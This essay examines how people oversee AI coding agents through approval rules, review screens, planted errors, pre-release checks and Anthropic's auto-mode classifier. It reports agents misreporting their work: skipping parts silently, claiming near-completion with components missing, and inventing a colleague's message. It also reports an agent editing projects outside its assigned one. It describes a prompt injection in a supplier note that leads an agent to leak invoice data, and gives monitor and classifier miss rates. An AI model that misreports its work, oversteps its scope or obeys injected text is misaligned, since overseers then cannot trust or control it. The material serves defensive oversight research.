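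| Action in the 1 a.m. session | Can the operator undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search the project's files | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Edit files on a branch | Yes, through version control | Allow, and review the whole change later |
| Merge into the main code | Usually | Let the test gate decide |
| Delete files outside the project | Only from a backup | Require a backup, then ask |
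| Publish the report | No, once people have read it | Hold until morning, then ask |
| Send a password to an outside server | No | Never |

In this scheme, only deletion can trigger an approval request during the night. "Hold until morning" may be the most useful answer for someone working late, but none of Yan's participants had that option.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. They also consider whether the action can be undone, since deleting a file that is easy to restore differs greatly from making a system change that can't be reversed. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt state whether the action can be rolled back. Yan suggests that a reversible action could proceed after a short countdown during which the user can cancel it.

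Such rules fail when they describe a command instead of its effect. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which Anthropic points out is practically the same as allowing everything. An operator who clicks "don't ask again" to dismiss a harmless request can create a rule this broad without intending to.

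Rules about where an agent may make changes also fail to catch unwanted edits inside the permitted area. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too. Every edit was permitted and reversible, but the extra ones were unwanted. Someone still has to read the finished change to catch edits like these.

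### Asking once about several actions

Batching replaces many small requests with one larger decision, and some usage figures support it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans may be easier to judge because they show what the actions are for. The difference overstates the benefit of batching, though, because people often reject a plan to improve it, even when it contains nothing dangerous.

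Batching approvals saves attention only if the batch is a single decision. Thirty commands listed above one Allow button take as long to read as thirty separate requests, and a bad one is easier to miss. Ancker and colleagues similarly found that clinicians ignored more reminders when more arrived per visit. "Rename this function in all 30 files" is one decision, while "Rename the function, update two packages and clear the old logs" is three, including a deletion.

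The batch also should not be too large. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only once at the end, because an early error can spread through the later work and force a restart. An operator could approve the plan at the start, let the agent do everything reversible, and decide again just before the first step that can't be undone. The gate then has to compare that step with the approved plan, since an agent can depart from it.

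### Predicting the operator's answer

Software can also learn what a person usually allows and answer for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues surveyed about 200 people on whether an assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel service. They then had a language model predict the rest of each person's answers from that person's earlier ones and from predictions based on people who had answered similarly.

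The system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. About 69% of the decisions were permissions, so always predicting permission would have been right about 69% of the time. Without any history of a person's choices, the system scored 66.9%, slightly worse than that. With a person's answers on one to four tasks, it reached 77.7%.

The system's errors matter more than its average accuracy. It allowed access in 15.2% of the cases where a person would have refused. Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4% by accepting only the most confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the person would still have to decide the rest. Accuracy was also low for some of the most sensitive data. It was 59.1% for payment details, though most of the errors there were refusals. The test counted only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out those that applied only once, which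 probably include many of the hardest cases.

A system can predict perfectly what someone will approve and still make a bad decision. When the assistant asked for data that participants wrongly believed the task needed, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A system that learns from those answers will learn to share too much. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline, and should not count by itself as a wish to allow the same thing in future. If a tired operator clicks Allow on everything late at night, a system that learns from those clicks would allow the same things during the day.

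A safer use of prediction is to propose rules for a rested person to confirm. Yan gives the example of a user who keeps approving messages to the same recipient. The software could offer a rule for that recipient and still ask about new recipients. The operator could review the proposed rules in the morning, alongside the list of approved actions, and discard any rules based on poor decisions made while tired.

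### When to ask about every action

Approval of every action had the highest blocking rate in Yan's experiment. Its lead over model review could be due to chance, but it took participants only about 22 seconds more over the simulated day. For a short task with 18 actions, that is little extra time to spend to see everything the agent does.

Asking a person for approval also helps in situations that no rule anticipated, because someone who reads a request can notice that it has nothing to do with the task. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, which normally holds the operating system. The practitioner asks why any deletion is needed and, if it is justified, carries it out personally. Another interviewee found individual requests easy to understand but lost track of what the agent was doing once the requests were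 switched off. In the survey, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

The companies that want to show fewer approval prompts accept part of this argument. Anthropic writes that its automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

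All of this assumes that the person reads each request. Asking about everything therefore suits a rested operator in a short session, especially with an unfamiliar agent or a system where an error would be serious, but it works badly after several hours and a hundred approvals. The operator could set a limit in advance, such as 20 requests in an evening, after which the agent may continue only with reversible work and must queue everything else for the morning. No study has established the right number, but it should probably be low, because Anthropic's testers were already missing most dangerous commands early in their sessions. The limit needs to be a setting in the harness, because a tired person is unlikely to stop and count.

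## What to show a reviewer, and how to test whether they are reading

A limit on requests leaves the operator with a few decisions, and those tend to be the hardest. Suppose the agent has worked for three hours and asks to publish its report. Whether publishing is safe may depend on a file the agent opened in the first ten minutes. Few people will remember that file at 1 a.m., so the screen has to show the relevant history.

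### When every step is allowed but the result is not

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in a note from one supplier, and these lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request doesn't show that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

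Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an allowed action completes a workflow that the user had forbidden. A reviewer can spot a transfer to a banned recipient from the request alone, but to spot the invoice leak they have to connect the attachment with the rows it came from and with a restriction set at the start. An operator could cause a similar leak by publishing a report with a table that the agent built hours earlier from a private customer file.

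Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which shows four things:

1. The user's original restriction, word for word.
2. The exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of what the agent did and not from the agent's own description. If any of these change after the review, the system checks again.
3. The combined effect of the action and the steps before it, in a statement directly above the buttons. In the example, it explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.
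4. Links to the recorded events behind that statement, with any missing evidence marked as missing.

The statement does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction. A separate program, the monitor, supplies the facts by recording every tool call and tracking where each file's contents came from. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor treats it as if it may contain something from everything the agent read to make it. This cautious rule keeps sensitive sources in the record, but it isn't enough to determine whether the action breaks the restriction, because a file of genuine totals is also derived from the raw rows. The monitor therefore also checks how the agent derived the file, then classes the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown.

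### What the fuller screen changed

Hossain and colleagues tested four layouts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per layout. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960. The first layout was a plain prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the original restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth, the new layout, presented the same facts as the log in a different arrangement.

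| | Plain prompt | Exact action | Full log | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Rearranging them lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range is from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the new layout may not have helped with this. People took about five seconds less per decision with the new layout than with the log.

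Both of the fuller screens took at least twice as long as the plain prompt, and people rated them more than 50% more demanding. A tired operator could probably manage a few such screens in a night, but not fifty. The test also differed from a normal evening's work, in which nearly every request is harmless. People miss targets more often when they are rare, so the 24.2% is probably optimistic for real use. The new layout did no better than the log when the danger ran through a chain of steps, perhaps because one statement can't convey a route through several files. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

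The monitor can also act as a gate without a reviewer. Hossain and colleagues ran attacks on agents built on two small language models and let the monitor block violations and unknown cases. The number of runs with unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, while each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The researchers suggest sending only the unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. That seems a better use of a reviewer than asking them to confirm results a program has already determined.

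But in a separate test of 120 violations, the monitor missed seven and classified six as unknown. A reviewer given a wrong summary may check less carefully than one given no summary, as happened with missing alerts in the prescribing experiment. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

### A clear account can raise confidence in a wrong answer

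*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how people review a trace, the account an agent leaves of its reasoning and actions. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps, summaries and screenshots.

One task in the first study was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common fault was that the agent estimated the youth price when it could not find it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held two.

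The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between layouts, so the comparison is rough. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. But an agent can carry out a step badly even when the plan is sensible, and a flowchart doesn't show how each step was carried out.

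For the third study, the researchers combined the most promising parts. The new screen marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the evidence. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new screen and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference of two answers in 48. Those who caught a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary one. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

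With so few participants, the rise in confidence could be anything from negligible to very large. A plausible cause is that the marks followed the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. The Cumulative Consent Ledger takes its facts from an independent record and gives no verdict, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. The two experiments differ too much to prove that this explains the contrast, but an operator would be wise not to let an agent mark its own requirements as met. A list of assumptions, such as "estimated the youth price", seems more useful than a list of ticks.

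### Thirty-six programmers and the faults that passed the tests

The trace studies asked people to judge answers, whereas *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026), asked 36 people who knew Python to finish programming tasks with a coding agent and hand over the result. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect, a fault that the tests did not catch, in the other two. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

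Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not simply accepted the code. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

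| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something the requirements put at risk | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop was between cases where they checked something and cases where they checked something relevant. If a gate had included the question "Have you tested this?", participants could have truthfully answered yes in 65 cases. A question such as "Which requirement do these tests not cover?" might work better. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that future systems highlight untested requirements, but they did not try this.

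A visible failure seems to have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so how quickly the effect fades is uncertain.

### Whether overseeing wears people out

Mitchell and colleagues expect these problems to worsen as people rely on agents more. Besides the loss of skill and attention that Bainbridge described, they warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, and a tired operator tends to approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can favour agents whose output discourages scrutiny, which leads to more careless approvals. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not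 observed it in a deployed agent.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions while the person tries to follow a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The results of the silent-defect experiment partly support both views. Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier programs turned out. But those who had often used agents before the experiment did no better than those who had rarely used them. People may therefore learn to check from feedback but learn little from ordinary use, which seldom shows them what they missed.

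Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem, but they argue that people need attention to use an explanation, and that no screen can make up for a session that has gone on too long. The trace studies support them, since a better display changed confidence more than accuracy. But in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the plainest screen and the fullest, so tools can help a good deal when the original screen leaves out the facts.

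Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the last objection, that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems (made them reliably pursue what people intend). They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. The trace studies suggest another reason for oversight, since some participants changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing part of the result, and an agent cannot follow a preference that its user has not yet formed.

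The evidence so far only partly supports the claim that overseeing AI itself impairs the overseer. Much of it concerns people who used AI to do their work, such as students writing essays, rather than people whose job was to approve AI output. Mitchell and colleagues' practical point, that having a reviewer does not guarantee a review, needs less proof. They list about two dozen remedies, some taken from research in other fields and some new. Several, such as breaks and planted errors, don't depend on tired reviewers noticing that they are tired.

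### Deciding before seeing the answer

People who see a recommendation first tend to anchor on it. A cognitive forcing function is a step built into a decision to make the person think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

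Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
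| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse than they did without help. Across all the questions, the designs made almost no difference to performance, so people who caught more of the AI's errors probably also rejected some good advice. That trade-off is reasonable when a wrong approval would do far more harm than a wrong refusal, as with publishing or deleting, but not for routine edits. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the result does not show that deciding first is best.

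Users do dislike forcing, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, they averaged 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped most among people who enjoy mental effort. If the benefit depends on willingness to think, an exhausted operator may gain less from forcing.

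In an agent session, the harness could prompt the operator with "Which files should this change touch?" and show the agent's list only after they answer. If the two lists differed, the operator would have something specific to investigate. The prompt is automatic, so the operator doesn't have to remember to do the check. They can still type "don't know" every time, so it works best when the question is short and appears rarely.

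### Planted errors

Airports test whether security officers are looking by inserting stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how a message tells officers that they missed a threat if they do not react in time. Officers also get a message when they catch one. The method lets officers see threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never receive, and produces a score.

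The score appears to reflect how well officers detect real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers over four years at a European airport, where the system aimed to plant one in 2.9% of bags. Officers who caught more planted threats also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

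It takes many planted images to score one person fairly. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is the usual minimum, provided that the images were hard enough. A standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

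```
new reliability = k × old / (1 + (k - 1) × old)
```

A test with a reliability of 0.7 at 100 images needs about 170 images to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues cite at least 0.8, and preferably above 0.9, as what a test should have before its result affects someone's job.

Small samples are a problem even for an operator who works alone and isn't compared with anyone. Someone who catches 7 of 10 planted errors could have a true detection rate between about 40% and 89%. For 70 of 100, the range is 60% to 78%. At 20 requests a night and the airport's rate of planting, reaching 100 planted errors would take nearly six months. One miss is therefore a poor measure of a person's detection rate, but it can still be a good reason to stop for the night, because stopping unnecessarily does little harm. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that a missed planted error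 could trigger a break.

Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), airport officers rated a sample of planted images, and 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers could learn to spot fakes instead of threats. In a later study by the same researchers, however, *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025), visible flaws occurred in about one image in six and had only a small effect on detection.

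Anthropic used the same technique in its study of paid testers, but only once per session and only to measure detection. The study therefore doesn't show whether planting actions regularly would keep an operator attentive. The airport results don't show this either, because an officer inspecting luggage has no other task during those minutes. Software needs to pick random times for the planted actions, because an operator who picked the times would know when to expect them. The gate must also block a planted action even if the operator approves it, so that a missed test does no harm.

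### Signs that a reviewer has stopped reading

Software can help detect fading attention without planting anything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each request while approving just as many, or spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. Participants in the silent-defect experiment averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, though some of the difference may be time spent on the repair. They also spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, which may reflect reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate good reviews from bad ones.

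A falling rate of disagreement may also be a warning, but like a high approval rate, it may only mean that the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study of alerts in primary care as support, but it is weak evidence that a falling rate signals fatigue, because busier clinicians did not ignore more alerts.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose two further signals, both untested. One is whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise. The other is whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could reveal the feedback loop they fear.

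They also warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. It is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being informative once people have a reason to aim for it. Staff who must spend a minute on each request can leave the window open for a minute. An operator who works alone and keeps the data on their own machine avoids most of these problems, and could use a sudden drop below their usual reading time as a cue to stop. Confidence would be a poor substitute for reading time, though participants rated their checking as somewhat more thorough for defects they caught (4.14 out of 5) than for those they missed (3.49).

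### Breaks, rotation and waiting until morning

European rules let airport officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a break or move to another post. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested whether that limit is necessary. In a one-hour laboratory task, officers who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes detected threats no better than those who worked straight through. In a four-month field study with sessions of up to an hour, officers caught a smaller share of planted threats as a session went on only when they had to inspect many images per minute. Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, but notes that people differed markedly.

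The pace of work mattered more than the length of the session, at least within an hour. An agent sets a fast pace, so slowing its requests may help as much as a scheduled break. These results provide little evidence about an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, because a ten-minute break does not replace sleep.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts that divide long or risky work among several people, and a reviewer who does not benefit from the approval. A person working alone at 1 a.m. has no one to take over and badly wants the agent to finish. The closest substitute is to postpone the decision until that person has slept. In the sleep experiments, participants who had slept did much better the next morning than those kept awake. This supports postponing, but the experiments don't show how many bad approvals a delay would prevent.

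An operator who waits until morning to review a request will have forgotten much of what the agent did, so the request should carry the original restriction, the exact action, its combined effect and the evidence, all saved when the agent made the request. The gate also has to recheck the facts before acting, since they may have changed overnight. The queue should hold only actions that are hard to undo, since a person who wakes up to forty requests will soon be approving them without reading them.

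## Checks that run before an output is released

A morning queue stays short only if software deals with most of an agent's output first. Pre-release checks can do this by holding each draft or proposed action until it passes. For the operator's report and the change it describes, the pipeline could work like this:

```
hold the draft or action

run the exact rules
    a fault the agent can fix: return it with the reason
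    a possible password, or a source with no record: hold for a person

ask a model judge about what the rules cannot test
    a fault the agent can fix: return it with the reason
    a doubt about something hard to undo: hold for a person
    no fault found: release

after every repair: start again from the top
after three failed repairs, or if a check gives no answer: hold for a person
```

An exact rule is a program that compares the output with a fixed pattern or a record, such as a catalogue of published articles. It always returns the same result for the same input. A model judge is a language model that reads the output and returns a verdict. It is slower and less predictable, but it can handle questions that have no reference answer. Running the exact rules first settles as many questions as possible without a model. Anthropic's current documentation describes this order for Claude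 Code's auto mode, in which software answers most approval requests. Auto mode applies the user's own fixed rules first, then allows reading files and making edits inside the project folder, and has a model review nearly everything else.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a pipeline with all three outcomes. Its agents translate a mathematical reference work into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. If a statement fails a check for a simple reason, such as a wrong sign, an agent repairs it. Harder cases go into a file for human review. Every repaired statement goes through the checks again, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Mei and Douglas also warn that an agent working alone can get stuck on a single problem, which is a reason to limit the number of repair attempts.

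### Scanning for passwords

Many services issue keys in a fixed format, and a private key usually begins with a standard header, so a program can search outgoing text for these patterns. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built such a search into Caper, a research system that checks an agent's commands. When Caper finds a credential, it reports the type but not the value. An operator's scanner should do the same, because an alert that prints the credential copies it into another log.

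A password made up by a person has no standard format, so a pattern search will probably miss it. A scanner could compare outgoing text with the passwords stored on the machine, but a program could defeat that check by encoding a password before sending it. Caper also records every time a command reads a file that usually holds credentials, even if the command prints nothing. In one test, the agent ran one of the project's scripts, which was supposed to check dependencies. The script read the project's password file and tried to send it out, although neither the request nor the command mentioned passwords.

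Scanning a change for passwords can miss a leak. For example, an agent can edit a deployment script so that it sends a password to a new destination the next time it runs. The scan finds nothing because the password is still in its usual place. Anthropic's documentation lists this among the changes that its model judge blocks, so this is an example of a problem to leave for the second stage.

The scan has to finish before anything leaves the machine. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that lets each command run, shows the agent what changed, and relies on the agent to undo any damage. Harm occurred in 21.2% of 682 tasks, slightly more than the 19.7% when nothing checked the commands. The researchers point out that an agent can't take back a credential it has already sent.

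### Looking up every citation

Court decisions are the best record of what happens when nobody checks citations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025. By October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 American ones, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

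These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem or contained unnoticed errors. Not every entry records a punishment. Vaquill counts a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. By his own account, he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with false citations after the court challenged him. The judge found bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, and in October 2026 she ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs. The later filings look more like a violation than a lapse, but a gate that looked up all 60 cases would have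 stopped the first brief either way.

A citation check could follow these steps:

```
for each source cited in the draft:
    find its record in a catalogue
    if there is no record: hold, "No record of this source"
    if the author, title or year differs: return for repair
    for each quotation from the source:
        if the words are not in the source's text: return for repair
```

How much this would catch depends on the type of error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Invented cases made up 53%, false quotations 20%, and wrong descriptions of real cases 26%. Perfect case lookups would find about half of these errors, and checking quotations against the sources would raise that to about three-quarters. A person or a model judge would have to read the source to find the rest. The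 true share of wrong descriptions is probably higher, because an opponent can spot an invented case much more easily than a misdescribed one.

Every catalogue has gaps, so a missing record does not prove that a source is invented. The rule therefore holds the draft instead of rejecting it. The catalogue should be an ordinary database, not another AI system's answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker based on the database.

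Repairs need checking too. In an Oregon case that Vaquill summarises, a party removed the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. An agent that receives the message "No record of this source" could easily do the same, and the next lookup would not catch it because the citation is gone. The pipeline should therefore compare the drafts from before and after the repair and hold any sentence that still makes a claim after its citation was removed.

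### Matching a claim to a record

Suppose the operator's report states that all tests pass. The merge gate already required a passing run, but the report may describe a different version. To check the sentence, a program needs a record that the agent did not write. The same method works for other claims about finished work:

| Claim in the report | Record to compare it with | What a mismatch can reveal |
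|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The test server's result for the exact commit | An older version, a failure or skipped tests |
| "The backup is complete" | The backup's time and size, and a trial restore | An old, empty or unusable backup |
| "All seven parts are finished" | The original list and the delivered files | A missing or empty file |
| "A colleague approved this" | The message in the system that sent it | An approval that never happened |

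In *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure*, published in June 2026, a developer describes almost accepting incomplete code from a sub-agent, an agent that handles one part of a larger job. The sub-agent had run out of time after writing 2,700 lines and reported that the work was about 80% complete. A comparison with the original brief showed that two of the main components and a test file were missing, and that another file was an empty skeleton. Two other sub-agents working on the same release returned similar reports, also with parts missing.

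The developer now compares the result with the brief whenever a sub-agent reports anything other than clean success. That condition seems too narrow, because the work of an agent that wrongly reports success would go unchecked. Mei and Douglas apply their version of this check to every output because they found that agents sometimes skip work without reporting it. Each equation in a chapter must either appear in the translation or be listed with the reason for its omission. If a chapter has 137 equations, the number translated and the number listed must add up to 137. A program can check this total without any mathematical knowledge, but it can't check whether the reasons are good.

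In a different project, the same developer's agent quoted a nonexistent message from a colleague, with a plausible time stamp, and drafted a reply to it. The developer added a hook that looks for message identifiers appearing nowhere else in the session's record. The hook can catch an invented identifier, but the accuracy of a quotation can only be checked against the original message.

### What a list of phrases can catch

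The developer also keeps a list of phrases that often accompany unfinished work, such as "for now", "out of scope", "minimal diff" (the smallest possible change) and "mostly there". One hook blocks any instruction to a sub-agent that contains one of these phrases. Another logs matches in the agent's final message but doesn't block anything. The first hook once blocked the developer's own instruction because it included "for now". The developer rewrote it, and the sub-agent then did clean work, but nobody knows what it would have done with the original wording.

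The phrase "for now" can be honest or evasive. "We are keeping the old database for now, and Ana will replace it on 12 March" describes a plan. Without the second clause, the sentence may describe a permanent decision that the writer would rather not defend. A search for "for now" flags both versions. The list also misses evasions that use other words, since an agent that may not write "for now" can write "in the interim". The developer accepts the false alarms and reviews them personally, which is reasonable only when the developer is alert.

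Phrase matching works better for text that has no place in a finished document. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a court filing that still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". A scan for leftover chatbot text would have stopped it. For an ambiguous phrase such as "for now", a match could trigger a more specific rule that requires a name and a date in the same paragraph. That rule would pass the first database sentence and return the second for repair, although an agent could satisfy it by inventing a date.

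### What Anthropic's classifier receives

Anthropic has published more about the classifier in auto mode than most developers publish about their checks. The classifier is a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block.

For each action that reaches it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the exact command the agent wants to run. According to Anthropic's engineering account, the software removes everything the agent wrote about its actions. Otherwise, an agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, and the classifier could allow the deletion even if that claim were false. The software also removes command results and the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker can plant instructions there.

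Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and command results to the classifier's input, but the classifier then did worse on real dangerous actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. A drawback of the chosen design is that if an agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or guessed. Anthropic has since given the classifier the project's instruction file and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a list of what is at risk.

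The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside, and a strict test of permission. A request to clean up branches, for example, does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. The classifier then works in two stages:

1. The first stage answers yes or no, without any reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
2. If the first stage blocks an action, the second stage receives the same information, reasons about it, and makes the final decision.

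The second stage never examines actions that the first one allowed. It can therefore remove false alarms, but it cannot find anything the first stage missed. Anthropic's results show the effect:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

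The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the plausible range is roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

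### How many alarms are real

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce many false alarms, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. The following calculation uses Anthropic's rates and assumes, for illustration, that 50 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous.

```
alarms = harmless actions × false-alarm rate
         + dangerous actions × (1 - miss rate)

first stage:  9,950 × 0.085 + 50 × 0.934 = 846 + 47   = 893
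both stages:  9,950 × 0.004 + 50 × 0.83  =  40 + 41.5 = about 81
```

The last column of the table shows what happens if only 5 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous:

| | First stage alone | Both stages | Both stages, 5 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 893 | 81 | 44 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 5% | 51% | 9% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 3 | 8 or 9 | 1 |

As the agent becomes safer, a larger share of the alarms are false, even though the classifier has not changed. Reviewers therefore have more and more reason to dismiss them.

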